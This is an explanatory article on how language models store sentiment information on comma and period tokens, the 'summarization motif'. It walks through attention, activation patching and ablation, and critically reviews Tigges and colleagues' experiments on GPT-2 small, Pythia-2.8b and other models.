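# How language models pool information about a text on its punctuation and separator tokens

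## What is a separator token, and how can it hold information about other words?

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words, pieces of words and punctuation marks. A separator token, or delimiter, such as a comma, period, question mark, colon or newline, marks a boundary in the text. In the sentence "John hates parties, and avoids them", the comma itself doesn't indicate how John feels, but the model's internal representation of it can include the information that his attitude is negative. When the model processes later tokens, it can get that information from the comma as well as from "hates".

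Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2024) named this pattern the summarization motif in *Language Models Linearly Represent Sentiment*, after tracing sentiment through several families of open models. (The name doesn't refer to asking a model to summarize a document.) They compare the comma to a special token that the designers of BERT, a 2018 language model, added for classifying the whole input. No one designs a comma for this purpose, so any such role it has comes from training.

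### The residual stream

The models in question are transformers, the design behind ChatGPT, Claude and most other current language models. A transformer turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers (GPT-3 has 96). No layer replaces a vector outright. Each layer computes something and adds it to what is already there, so the vector at any position is a running total, which researchers call the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of these models, write the step from one layer to the next as

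$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the residual stream after layer $\ell$, and $h'_\ell$ is the stream partway through the layer, after the attention output has been added. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) processes each position separately, and only attention moves information between positions.

In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) argue that the vector at the comma represents more than the comma, because they believe the residual stream at a token often devotes part of its space to other tokens. The vector has room for this information, since it has hundreds of dimensions in a small model and can have tens of thousands in a large one, while the token's original embedding mostly occupies a small fraction of them. Whatever a layer writes into the remaining space stays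 there unless a later layer removes it.

To find a concept such as "negative attitude" in the several thousand numbers of the residual stream, researchers usually look for a direction. If positive and negative text separate along some unit vector $\hat d$, then the projection $\hat d \cdot h$ measures how positive or negative the residual stream $h$ is at a given position. This $\hat d$ is the sentiment direction. Barez and colleagues caution that finding a direction that works for any concept doesn't mean it is the only way, or the whole way, in which the model represents that concept.

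### Attention and the causal mask

Each layer contains several attention heads, which run in parallel. From the residual stream at every position, a head computes three shorter vectors. In the plain-words account of *KV Cache Compression Through the Lens of Transform Coding* (2026), the query stands for what a token is looking for, the key for what it offers, and the value for the content it contributes. The head scores the query of token $i$ against the key of every token $j$, converts the scores into weights that add up to 1, and takes the weighted sum of the values:

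$$A_{ij} = \mathrm{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}} + M_{ij}\right), \qquad r_i = \sum_j A_{ij}\, v_j$$

The softmax turns scores into weights by exponentiating each score and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. Dividing the scores by the square root of $d_k$, the dimension of the queries and keys, stops them from growing so large that nearly all the weight goes to one token. The matrix $W_O$ then maps the result $r_i$ back to the dimension of the residual stream, and the head adds it to the stream at position $i$. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) compares the process to a memory in which the weights pick out the addresses that match a request, and the output is an average of the contents stored there.

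The term $M_{ij}$ is the causal mask. It is zero when token $j$ is at or before token $i$, and minus infinity when $j$ comes later. Since the exponential of minus infinity is zero, later tokens get no weight. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani et al., 2017), which introduced the transformer, used the mask so that the model's prediction at each position depends only on the text up to that point.

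The mask restricts which positions can hold a summary of the clause. "John" comes first, so its vector can never contain anything about hating parties, however many layers the model has. The vector at "hates" can include information about John but not about what he hates. "Parties" is the first position with access to the whole clause, but its vector also has to represent parties. The comma comes next and has almost no meaning of its own, so it is the first position that can hold the whole clause without having to represent much else. The architecture permits a model to use the comma this way, but experiments are needed to find out whether a given model does.

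### An invented example with numbers

A model might complete the prompt "John hates parties, and tonight he feels very" with "nervous" or "excited". This example uses made-up figures and a model far simpler than any real one. In it, "hates" has a value of −4 along the sentiment direction, every other token starts at 0, and the heads copy the −4 unchanged.

In the first layer, a head at the comma gives "hates" a score of 2 and gives "John", "parties" and the comma scores of 0. The exponentials are 7.39, 1, 1 and 1, so "hates" gets a weight of 7.39/10.39, or about 0.71. The head adds 0.71 × (−4) = −2.84 to the comma, which now has a negative value.

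In the second layer, a head at "very" puts a weight of 0.5 on the comma and 0.1 on "hates", with the rest going to tokens that have no sentiment value. "Very" receives 0.5 × (−2.84) = −1.42 from the comma and 0.1 × (−4) = −0.40 from "hates". The total of −1.82, most of which came through the comma, pushes the prediction towards "nervous".

Elhage and colleagues call such a pair of heads a virtual attention head, because the two act together like one head whose attention pattern is the product of their patterns. Here the product is 0.5 × 0.71, or about 0.36, so "very" behaves as if it had attended to "hates" with that much extra weight. Unlike direct attention, the route through the comma needs an additional layer and loses some of the signal (−4 became −2.84 at the comma). Its advantage is that a later token can get combined information from one position. If the clause had been "John doesn't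 exactly hate parties", a later token attending directly to the words would have to combine several of them, whereas the comma could already hold the combined result. A model can use both routes at once, and their contributions add up in the residual stream, so an experiment has to separate them carefully.

### The KV cache

A model generates text one token at a time, and each new token needs the keys and values of all the tokens before it. The model stores these for each layer in a key-value (KV) cache so that it doesn't have to recompute them at every step. Each new token adds its own key and value to the cache, then reads the whole cache. *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall* (2026) puts the cache's size at 0.52 megabytes per token for a model with 405 billion parameters. At that rate, a text of 100,000 tokens takes up about 52 gigabytes.

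In the invented example, the comma's second-layer value already contains the negative sentiment when it enters the cache. If someone then deleted the cached entries for "hates", the copy at the comma would survive. The weight on the comma would rise from 0.5 to about 0.56, because the softmax would divide the same total among fewer tokens, and "very" would receive −1.58 from the comma. Methods that save memory by keeping separators and discarding the words between them rely on something like this. How well they can work depends on how much of a clause's information the separator holds, and a single number for sentiment doesn't record who hates what.

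### How researchers test where the information is

The simplest tool is a probe, a small classifier that researchers train to predict something, such as John's attitude, from the comma's vector alone. If the probe succeeds, the information is present, but the model may not use it. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, a review of the method, notes that early work largely assumed it did. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) makes the same point about more recent models. A token can also influence the output even where a probe recovers little from it, according to *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025), which studies vision models that count objects. To show that a comma affects the output, researchers therefore have to change its vector and see what happens.

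Activation patching, which Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) describe in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, does this with a pair of prompts. The experimenter runs the model on a source prompt, say "John loves parties, and tonight he feels very", and saves its activations. The experimenter then runs the "hates" version, but overwrites one activation, such as the comma's value vector, with the saved one and lets the rest of the computation proceed as usual. If the prediction moves towards "excited", the comma held some of the information that differs between the two prompts.

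To measure the movement, researchers mostly use the logit difference. A logit is the score a model gives to a possible next token before it converts the scores to probabilities, and *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) defines the measure as

$$LD(r, r') = \mathrm{Logit}(r) - \mathrm{Logit}(r')$$

with $r$ the right answer and $r'$ the wrong one. Where many words would do for an answer, Tigges and colleagues average the difference over a set of positive words and a set of negative ones.

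Suppose that in the invented model, each unit of negative sentiment at "very" raises the logit of "nervous" minus that of "excited" by one, and that "loves" has a value of +4. Suppose also that the experimenter freezes the attention weights by reusing those from the original run in the patched run. Otherwise, a change at the comma might also change how much attention the comma gets. The interventions on the second layer then have the following effects.

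| Intervention (invented numbers) | Sentiment from the comma | Sentiment from "hates" | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −1.42 | −0.40 | +1.82 |
| Patch the comma only | +1.42 | −0.40 | −1.02 |
| Patch "hates" only, comma held fixed | −1.42 | +0.40 | +1.02 |
| Patch both | +1.42 | +0.40 | −1.82 |
| Set the comma's sentiment to zero | 0 | −0.40 | +0.40 |

In the last row the model still answers "nervous", so counting right and wrong answers would show no effect, even though most of the model's preference for that answer has gone. The logit difference does show this change, which is a large part of why Heimersheim and Nanda trust it most. They also point out that a patch that merely damages the model can lower the logit of one answer and so look like a meaningful shift. Checking the two logits separately guards against this.

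The direction of the patch also matters. Copying an activation from the altered prompt into the original one tests whether the original activation was necessary for the behaviour. Copying from the original into the altered one tests whether that activation is sufficient to restore it. The two tests can give different results. If the comma and the word "hates" could each produce the behaviour alone, overwriting the comma would change little, and some models have backup heads that partly take over when another head fails. A weak effect at the comma therefore doesn't prove that the comma held no relevant information. Researchers also run both tests on whole groups of tokens, erasing only the separators to test necessity, or everything except the separators to test sufficiency. All of these results apply only to the kind of prompt tested, and patching "loves" into "hates" can locate only what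 differs between those two prompts.

Erasing of this kind is ablation, which needs no second prompt. If $a$ is the activation, zero ablation replaces it with 0, and mean ablation replaces it with its average $\bar a$ over some set of texts. Directional ablation removes only the component along one direction:

$$a \;\to\; a - (\hat d \cdot a)\,\hat d$$

A common variant, mean ablation, replaces the removed component with its average instead of leaving it at zero. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that zero is an arbitrary value for the model rather than a neutral one. The average is closer to what the model normally encounters. Mean ablation also deletes less, since it removes the information that varies across the texts and preserves what they share, according to *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024). A comma's vector averaged over many commas would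 still mark a comma but would no longer distinguish John's clause from anyone else's.

Performance can drop after an ablation because the model lost information it needed, or because the replacement value passed misleading information to later layers, for instance by clashing with the rest of the text. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, call these causes deletion and spoofing. Only deletion is evidence that the comma held something useful, and accuracy alone doesn't distinguish the two. Intervening along a single direction changes less of the model's activity, but it can also mislead researchers. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) describes an "interpretability illusion" in which a successful patch of this kind gives a false picture of how the model normally gets its answer.

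The last measure, which requires no intervention, is how much an attention head adds from each token. A head multiplies each token's value vector by its attention weight and sums the results, so a large weight on a comma moves almost nothing if the comma's value vector is very short. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, therefore measure the length of what is added, $\lVert \alpha f(x) \rVert$, where $\alpha$ is the attention weight and $f(x)$ is the value vector after the output matrix. A simpler version, value-weighted attention, multiplies the weight by the length of the value vector before the output matrix is applied. A weight of 0.6 on a vector of length 0.1 gives 0.06, while a weight of 0.1 on a vector of length 4 gives 0.4. The correction matters especially for punctuation, because heads sometimes concentrate their attention on a token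 that contributes little, known as an attention sink. Even the corrected figure only estimates how much a head moves from a token. It doesn't identify the content or show whether later layers use it.

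## How was sentiment traced to commas and periods?

The summarization motif turned up during Curt Tigges's search for the attention heads that models use to judge sentiment. Oskar Hollinsworth worked on the sentiment direction, and Atticus Geiger and Neel Nanda were their mentors. The results first appeared in a 2023 preprint by Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues, *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, and a revised version followed in 2024 at BlackboxNLP, a workshop on interpreting language models. The preprint cites an earlier project by Mathwin and colleagues on how GPT-2 small predicts gendered pronouns, in which the model also stored information on a later token than the one it came from.

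Tigges and colleagues found the sentiment direction by recording the residual stream at the adjective in short invented movie reviews and looking for the direction that best separated positive adjectives from negative ones. They got similar results with simple clustering, logistic regression, and a method that adjusts the direction until patching along it changes the model's answer as much as possible.

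### Working backwards from the answer

A circuit is a part of a model that accounts for much of its behaviour on one task. Tigges and colleagues used path patching to find circuits. This is a form of activation patching that Wang and colleagues introduced in 2022. Ordinary patching replaces a head's output for every later component, so a change in the answer could have come through any of them. Path patching replaces the output only along a chosen route. Suppose head A comes before head B. The experimenter gives B the input it would have received if A had processed the flipped prompt, lets only the components after B change, and holds the rest at their original values. If the answer changes, B was using A's output.

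The experimenter starts at the final token and uses path patching to find the attention heads that directly affect the answer. The experimenter then looks at which tokens those heads attend to, and uses path patching again to find the earlier heads that supply them with information. Each round goes one level further back. Tigges and colleagues used the smallest model that could do each task.

### The movie-review circuit in GPT-2 small

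GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019, has 12 layers with 12 heads each. It had to continue the prompt "I thought this movie was ADJECTIVE, I VERBed it. Conclusion: This movie is". The adjective and the verb are either both positive, such as "incredible" and "enjoyed", or both negative, such as "horrible" and "hated". The logit difference compares five positive continuations, including "great", with five negative ones, including "terrible".

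Some attention heads at the final "is" attend directly to the adjective and the verb. But when Tigges and colleagues patched the attention output at each position in turn, they found that it also mattered at one earlier position, the second "movie", just before the end.

Patching any one of four heads reduced the logit difference by at least 5%. The heads are 8.5, 9.2, 10.1 and 10.4, where 8.5 means head 5 in layer 8, counting both from zero. Heads 10.1 and 10.4 attend mostly to the adjective and the verb. Head 8.5 attends mostly to the second "movie", and head 9.2 attends to "movie" and the adjective.

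The word "movie" has no sentiment of its own, so an earlier component must have written sentiment to its position. Path patching with heads 8.5 and 9.2 as receivers identified two heads in layer 7, 7.1 and 7.5. At the second "movie", both attend to the adjective and the verb. Patching the paths from these heads to 8.5 and 9.2 shifted the logit difference by 7% for head 7.1 and by 4% for head 7.5. Tigges and colleagues didn't find this effect at other token positions, so they think the model writes sentiment to "movie" in particular.

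Lowering the threshold added three weaker heads, for a total of nine. In the completed circuit, heads 6.4, 7.1 and 7.5 copy sentiment from the adjective and the verb to "movie". Heads 8.5, 9.2 and 9.10 copy it from "movie" to "is". Heads 10.1, 10.4 and 11.9, along with 9.2, also copy it to "is" directly from the adjective and the verb.

The summary token in this circuit is a noun, not a punctuation mark. The prompt has a comma, a period, a newline and a colon between the adjective and the end, but the patching showed no sign that the model used any of them to hold the summary. GPT-2 small is therefore an example of the summarization motif but provides no evidence about commas. The effects of 7% and 4% are also small, and much of the sentiment reaches the last token directly.

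To check the whole circuit, Tigges and colleagues patched it at the adjective and verb positions. This reversed the model's preference in 97% of cases and lowered the logit difference by 75%. When they patched only along the sentiment direction, the preference reversed in 58.3% of cases and the logit difference fell by 54.8%. Most of the information the circuit uses from the two words therefore lies along that direction. This test covers both routes at once, so it doesn't isolate the route through "movie".

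Earlier layers can also change the sentiment at a word before the heads copy it. In "Don't doubt it", the residual stream at "doubt" starts out negative along the sentiment direction and becomes positive after a few layers. Tigges and colleagues tested 27 such examples in GPT-2 small, and the sign changed in 96% of them when measured along the direction found by clustering. Some of the model's MLP neurons respond to negated sentiment words, including one in layer 3 that activates on "hesitate" after a negation. So the model seems to combine negations with sentiment words at least partly at the word itself, before any summary token receives the result. The circuit analysis dealt almost entirely with attention heads, and the role of the MLPs is still mostly unexplored.

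### The party-story circuit in Pythia-2.8b

A movie review of this kind contains only one opinion, so the model can use any sentiment it finds. Tigges and colleagues also wrote ToyMoodStory, a set of stories about two people with opposite opinions. A story might begin "John hates parties, and avoids them whenever possible". The next sentence is about Mary, who loves parties and joins them. Both then get an invitation to a grand gala, and the prompt ends with "John feels very". The logit difference is between "nervous" and "excited".

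The preprint by Tigges and colleagues describes the prompts in full. The names come from a list of 13, and half the prompts ask about the first person and half about the second. The two people always disagree, one liking something and the other disliking it, so adding up the positive and negative words would not favor either answer. The model has to connect the right attitude with the right person. For the heavier computations, Tigges and colleagues used only the first 16 prompts.

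GPT-2 small can't do this task. The smallest model that could was Pythia-2.8b, which has 2.8 billion parameters and belongs to a family of open models that the research group EleutherAI built for this kind of study. It has 32 layers with 32 heads each, or 1,024 in all. For the flipped prompts, Tigges and colleagues swapped the two attitudes, so that John loves parties and Mary hates them.

In path patching, the five heads with the largest direct effect on the answer were 12.2, 14.4, 17.19, 20.10 and 22.5. From the token "very", these heads' value-weighted attention is always highest to the second "John" or "feels", rather than to "hates" or any other word in the opening sentences. Neither of those two tokens indicates an attitude to parties, but attention from both is highest to the comma at the end of "John hates parties", about 30 tokens earlier.

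The same head can do different things at different positions. The table gives the main heads and what they read at each place.

| Head | What it reads from the second "John" and from "feels" | What it reads from "very" |
|---|---|---|
| 12.17 | The comma after "John hates parties" | No role found |
| 12.2, 14.4 and 20.10 | The comma after "John hates parties" | The second "John" and "feels" |
| 17.19 | Doesn't read the comma | Mainly the second "John" and "feels", and also the periods that end the two opening sentences |
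| 22.5 | Doesn't read the comma | Almost only "feels" |

One route through the circuit starts with negative sentiment on the comma. In layer 12, head 12.17 copies it to the second "John" and to "feels". In layer 22, head 22.5 reads it from "feels" and writes to "very", which raises the score of "nervous". The information is therefore held at two intermediate places, first at a punctuation mark and then at a name or a verb near the end of the prompt. Tigges and colleagues count both as summarization.

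The order of the layers shows that the list of heads is incomplete. Heads 12.2 and 12.17 run in parallel, so neither can use what the other writes. When 12.2 reads "John" and "feels" from the position of "very", it can use only what layers 0 to 11 put there. All the heads in the table are in layer 12 or later, so some component outside the table must have supplied that information. Tigges and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't try to reverse-engineer the entire circuit.

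They did test whether the comma matters to the heads that attend to it. They patched the routes to heads 12.2 and 12.17 from the commas and from the words before them, and patching the routes from the commas reduced performance the most. The 2024 version concludes that these heads rely "primarily" on the comma, while the preprint said "partially" for the same experiment. The later wording is reasonable if it means that the comma contributes most, but the heads also attend to other words in the phrase.

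The comma can't hold everything the story says about John, because "avoids them whenever possible" comes after it. Only the period can include information from the whole sentence, and head 17.19 is the only main head that reads the periods directly.

It is also unclear how the heads select between the two commas. The story has a comma after John's attitude and another after Mary's, and the heads attend to the one that belongs to the person in the question. The commas' key vectors must therefore differ in some way that the model can match to the second "John". John's comma might carry his name, or just a mark that it belongs to the first person in the story. Either way, it holds more than a single value for sentiment, but the circuit analysis doesn't show what else it holds.

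### Do the same heads read the comma and the words?

Tigges and colleagues patched commas and the phrases before them separately in Pythia-2.8b and measured how much each head contributed to the drop in the logit difference. Some heads responded mainly to the phrases and others mainly to the commas, while one responded strongly to both. If some heads simply attended to anything with strong sentiment, whether a word or a punctuation mark, the same heads should have responded to both. Tigges and colleagues call the two sets of heads "semi-separate" and suggest that models may develop a specific ability to read summaries.

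This counts against the simplest version of the sceptic's explanation. But the difference could be partly due to timing, since the comma contains no information about sentiment until an earlier layer has written it there. Heads in the first few layers can read sentiment only from the words, even if they would read it from the comma if it were there.

### What writes the sentiment onto the comma?

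In GPT-2 small, the circuit includes both the heads that write to the summary token and the heads that read from it. For the commas in Pythia-2.8b, only the reading side is known in any detail. Tigges and colleagues looked into which components write to the comma but "did not flesh this out in full detail", and left it to future work. They had found their first examples of summarization and turned to measuring how much it matters. They later repeated the comma patching in Pythia-6.9b, Mistral-7b, two Gemma models and two Qwen models, but didn't trace the circuit in any of them.

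As of December 2026, no published work appears to have identified the heads that write sentiment to the comma, or to have repeated the party-story circuit analysis in a newer model. The specific heads would probably be different there. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024) found that the heads performing a function can change during training while the overall algorithm stays the same, and that similar algorithms tend to appear in models of different sizes. If that also holds for the party stories, larger models would use a similar chain of summaries, with different and probably more heads.

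*How Do LLMs Generate Contrastive Sentiments?* (Nguyen, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2026) is the closest later work on sentiment circuits, but it traces no route through punctuation. It covers GPT-2, Pythia-410M and Llama-3.2-1B, which had to reverse the sentiment of a text in prompts such as "Positive: This movie is good. Negative: This movie is". Three of the heads that stand out in GPT-2 (7.5, 10.1 and 10.4) are also in the movie-review circuit. In the example the paper plots, head 10.1 attends from the final "is" to "good" with a weight of 0.54 and barely attends to the period after it, which fits its earlier role of reading the sentiment word directly. Head 7.5, which wrote to "movie" in the earlier circuit, here moves information from the label "Negative" to the last token.

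Other studies used methods that couldn't identify the heads that write sentiment to punctuation. Hatua (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of GPT-2*, patched GPT-2 one layer at a time. Layers 0 to 3 responded most to individual sentiment words, and the effects of negation and sarcasm peaked in the last layer. Patching a whole layer doesn't distinguish between its heads. Chauhan, Chaudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Punctuations and Predicates in Language Models*, tested periods and question marks directly, but also on the output of whole layers. *Do LLMs "Feel"?* (2025) tested individual heads for their effect on emotion, but measured that effect at the last token, so a head that wrote only to a comma would appear to have no effect.

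Outside work on sentiment, *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) breaks a model's weight matrices into small components and labels what each responds to. For one attention head in layer 1, the three components that best match what the head reads all have labels related to punctuation. This helps explain how a head can select punctuation marks to read from, but not how information gets onto them.

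*How VLMs Plan What's Next* (2026) comes closer to tracing both what a comma takes in and how it affects the output, in a model that processes images and text. The model lists items from the panels of an image, separated by commas. At layer 21, certain heads at the comma put about 52% of their image attention on the next panel and only 4% on the panel just listed. When the experimenters altered the model's place in the list and then restored the comma's original residual stream at layer 23 or later, the original answer returned in 99.4% of cases. The comma clearly affects the answer here, but it holds a place in a list rather than sentiment. The model also seems to work out its next item at the comma, whereas the comma in the party stories stores information for tokens that come much later.

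## How much of the model's sentiment judgement rests on punctuation?

Some heads in Pythia-2.8b's party-story circuit read the comma, but a head can read a token without having much effect on the answer. In three experiments that Tigges and colleagues ran on the same model, punctuation contributed roughly a fifth to a half of the sentiment judgement, depending on the text and the measure.

### Patching the punctuation in the party stories

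Tigges and colleagues ran the model on a party story while replacing the value vectors at chosen tokens with those from the flipped version. They then measured the change in the logit difference.

| Value vectors replaced | Held fixed | Change in logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Words before the comma | Attention weights, and value vectors at commas and periods | −38% |
| Commas and periods | Attention weights | −37% |
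| All | Attention weights | −75% |

If these figures are plain percentage changes, which the paper's glossary gives as the default, −100% would leave the model with no preference and −200% would completely reverse its preference. The words and the punctuation have almost equal effects, which add up to the total. Tigges and colleagues conclude that half of the phrases' effect on the answer passes through the summaries.

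The researchers froze the attention weights so that the patch wouldn't also change how much attention each token gets. Otherwise, the model "could simply avoid attending to the commas". The experiment therefore measures only the content that heads take from each token. It can't show whether the model, with its attention unfrozen, would attend more to the words if the comma's content contradicted them. It also doesn't measure any effect of the comma's content on where heads attend, such as whether they select John's comma rather than Mary's.

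The two versions of the paper also differ on which tokens were patched to get the −37%. The 2023 preprint describes a patch on "the two commas alone", while the 2024 version gives the same number for two commas and two periods. If the later description is right, the comparison favors the punctuation, because the period can also hold sentiment from "avoids". The patch on the words, as Tigges and colleagues describe it, covers only the phrase before the comma, not "avoids".

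The 2024 version repeats the experiment in six more models. The last column below divides the effect of the punctuation by the total effect.

| Model | All | Words before the comma | Commas and periods | Punctuation ÷ total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8b | −75% | −38% | −37% | 49% |
| Pythia-6.9b | −152% | −46% | −68% | 45% |
| Mistral-7b | −155% | −16% | −100% | 65% |
| Gemma-2b | −152% | −68% | −42% | 28% |
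| Gemma-7b | −120% | −42% | −52% | 43% |
| Qwen-1.8b | −181% | −71% | −72% | 40% |
| Qwen-7b | −145% | −32% | −36% | 25% |

Punctuation matters in all seven models, which is good evidence that the effect isn't specific to Pythia-2.8b. The claim that punctuation carries half of the effect is less general. In the six added models, the separate effects of words and punctuation add up to less than the effect of the full patch, and in Qwen-7b to less than half of it (68% against 145%). One possible reason is that the words and the punctuation can each support the original answer alone. Another is that the full patch may cover tokens such as "avoids" that belong to neither group. Tigges and colleagues say in one place that it covers all value vectors and in another that it covers the full phrase, including commas.

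None of these figures has an error bar, and some may be based on only 16 prompts. The stories also share one template, with the punctuation always in the same places.

### Adding irrelevant text

In the second experiment, Tigges and colleagues stated each person's attitude in its own short sentence, such as "John loves parties," and added irrelevant text after it, for instance about the red hat John wears when cycling through the city. They patched either the periods or the words before them, then divided the effect of patching the periods by the effect of patching the words.

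| Irrelevant tokens after each attitude | Effect of periods ÷ effect of words | Periods' share if the two effects add up |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.29 | 22% |
| 10 | 0.63 | 39% |
| 18 | 0.92 | 48% |
| 22 | 1.15 | 53% |

With 22 added tokens, the periods had 15% more effect than the words. Tigges and colleagues take this as a sign that the model relies more on summaries as the distance grows. They suggest that summaries may matter more in models that handle longer texts, but call the results only a first step.

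The ratio could also rise without the model using the periods more. Suppose that patching the periods always changed the logit difference by 10%, while the effect of patching the words fell from 34% to 9%. The ratio would go from 0.29 to 1.11, close to the published trend. The published results give only the ratios, so they don't show whether the effect of the periods grew or the effect of the words shrank. In either case, the effect of the periods would hold up better over distance than that of the words.

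The added text changes more than distance. It moves the period and the words just before it further from the question by the same amount, but it also contains verbs, commas, periods and the pronoun "he". These tokens compete for attention, and some of them could pick up information about John's attitude and pass it on. If the patch on the periods included those in the added text, it would also have covered more tokens in the longer stories. The preprint's wording suggests that it covered only the periods at the end of the attitudes, but the later version just says "periods". Testing the same amount of added text before the whole story would help separate the effect of length from the effect of the intervening text.

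The wording of the stories matters about as much as the added text. In the first experiment, the effect of the punctuation divided by the effect of the words was 37/38, or 0.97. In the second, with nothing added, it was 0.29. The original stories have a comma and a second clause in each opening sentence, so they have more punctuation and more text between "hates" and the question.

Four points between 0 and 22 tokens are too few to predict what happens in a long document. A straight line through the first and last points would give a ratio of about 4 at 100 tokens, but the real ratio might level off, or both effects might fade. A long text also has paragraph breaks and repeated names that could hold the same information. Tigges and colleagues reported the distance experiment for one model and didn't include it in the replications.

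### Removing commas from real film reviews

The third experiment uses the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, which contains 10,662 one-sentence film reviews with human sentiment labels. Tigges and colleagues added "Review Sentiment:" to the end of each review and checked whether Pythia-2.8b gave a higher probability to "positive" or "negative". They kept only reviews that contained at least one comma and that the model classified correctly, so accuracy started at 100%. They also required the answers to be among the model's ten most likely next tokens.

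In every layer, they then replaced the component along the sentiment direction with its average, either at all tokens or only at the commas. In a separate test, they replaced the whole residual stream at each comma with the average comma vector from the same layer.

| What they replaced with an average | Where | Change in logit difference | Accuracy afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Component along the sentiment direction | All tokens | −71% | 62% |
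| Component along the sentiment direction | Commas | −18% | 82% |
| Whole residual stream | Commas | −17% | 81% |
| Component along random directions | All tokens | Under 1% | Over 99% |

Guessing would give an accuracy of 50%, so the model had 50 points to lose. Removing the sentiment direction everywhere cost 38 of them, or 76%, and removing it only at the commas cost 18, or 36%. By this measure the commas account for 18/38, or 47%, of the effect, which is the "nearly half" in the preprint's abstract. (The 50% assumes equal numbers of positive and negative reviews. Keeping only correct answers could upset that balance if the model favored one of them.)

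Measured by logit difference, the commas' share is much smaller, at 18/71, or about 25%. The two measures differ because accuracy depends only on which answer is ahead, while the logit difference also depends on the size of the lead. Five invented reviews show how this can happen. Each number is the right answer's lead over the wrong one, and each ablation lowers every lead by the same amount.

| Ablation (invented numbers) | Lead in each of the five reviews | Average lead | Right answers |
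|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10, 0.40, 1.50, 1.50, 1.50 | 1.00 | 5 |
| Commas, −0.18 each | −0.08, 0.22, 1.32, 1.32, 1.32 | 0.82 | 4 |
| All tokens, −0.71 each | −0.61, −0.31, 0.79, 0.79, 0.79 | 0.29 | 3 |

The comma ablation causes half of the errors but a quarter of the change in the logits, because a small change is enough to reverse the model's answer on the first review. If the ablation had reduced every lead by 18%, no answer would have changed. The real reviews must therefore differ in how narrowly the model gets them right, in how much its judgement depends on their commas, or both.

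A quarter is the better estimate of how much sentiment passes through the commas. The "nearly half" figure measures how many decisions change, and it gives a lot of weight to reviews where the model was barely right to begin with. The quarter is a share of what the sentiment direction contributes, and the commas account for a smaller share, 17% or 18%, of the model's whole preference for the right answer.

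These figures cover only commas. The experiment left the period at the end of a review and the colon in "Review Sentiment:" intact, so punctuation as a whole could account for more. Tigges and colleagues also point out that they did not try to pick reviews in which a comma ends a phrase that expresses sentiment. In "a funny, moving film", for example, the comma has access to only the first of the two adjectives.

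Tigges and colleagues also tested the model on 1,000 positive and 1,000 negative reviews from the Internet Movie Database, most of them several sentences long. Removing the sentiment direction from every token lowered accuracy from 100% to 57%. They didn't report the effect of removing it from only the commas or periods, so the result is evidence that the model uses the sentiment direction, but it doesn't show how much the model relies on punctuation.

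### How well do the film-review figures hold up?

Testing only reviews that the model got right makes the losses look larger, because accuracy can only fall from 100%. In an unselected sample, the ablation would also turn some wrong answers into right ones. A later experiment avoids this problem for the ablation at every token. *Nine Emotion Centroids* (Radwan, 2026) used 872 sentences from SST-2, a two-class version of the treebank, without selecting those the model got right. It derived a direction from short stories about eight emotions and a neutral state, removed that direction at every token and layer, and used a trained classifier to read the sentiment from what remained.

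| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 88.0% | 82.5% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 84.4% | 68.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 87.6% | 50.5% |

Random directions caused an average loss of at most 0.88 points. A large loss can therefore occur even when the items aren't selected, but its size varies widely between models. Radwan didn't test punctuation separately.

A more serious gap is that neither the main text nor the appendix of the 2024 version reports removing the sentiment direction from an equal number of non-comma tokens. Sentiment may spread to many of the tokens after an emotional word, in which case removing it from "and" or "film" could do as much damage as removing it from a comma. The random directions don't address this, because they test whether the direction matters, not whether the position does. The party-story circuit is some evidence that commas are special,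 since its heads attend to the comma more than to the words around it, but that is a different task with a fixed template.

*Some Tokens Behave like Magnets* (2026) ran such a control on SST-2. Ablating tokens that it classes as "attracting" in the late layers did much more harm than zeroing an equal number of random tokens. The choice of tokens can therefore matter as well as their number. But the paper didn't select tokens for being punctuation, so the result doesn't show whether ablating commas would also do more harm than zeroing random tokens.

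The random directions are also a weak control for the size of the intervention. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a token's activation usually has only a small component along a random direction, so removing that direction changes little. Khan, Ather and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?*, corrected for this in two small Qwen2.5 models. They removed a group of emotion directions, but scaled the removal down in each example until it changed the activations only as much as removing a random group of the same rank did. On tweets, removing the emotion directions lowered performance by 2.39 and 1.10 points more than removing the random ones. On SST-2, the differences were only 0.66 and 0.57 points, and neither was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

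Those losses are far smaller than the 38 points in Pythia-2.8b, but the experiments aren't equivalent. Khan and colleagues intervened in a single layer, used directions for emotions rather than one fitted to change a sentiment answer, and often removed only part of the emotion component. Their result doesn't refute the earlier one, but it shows that the "under 1%" figure for random directions is an easy baseline to exceed.

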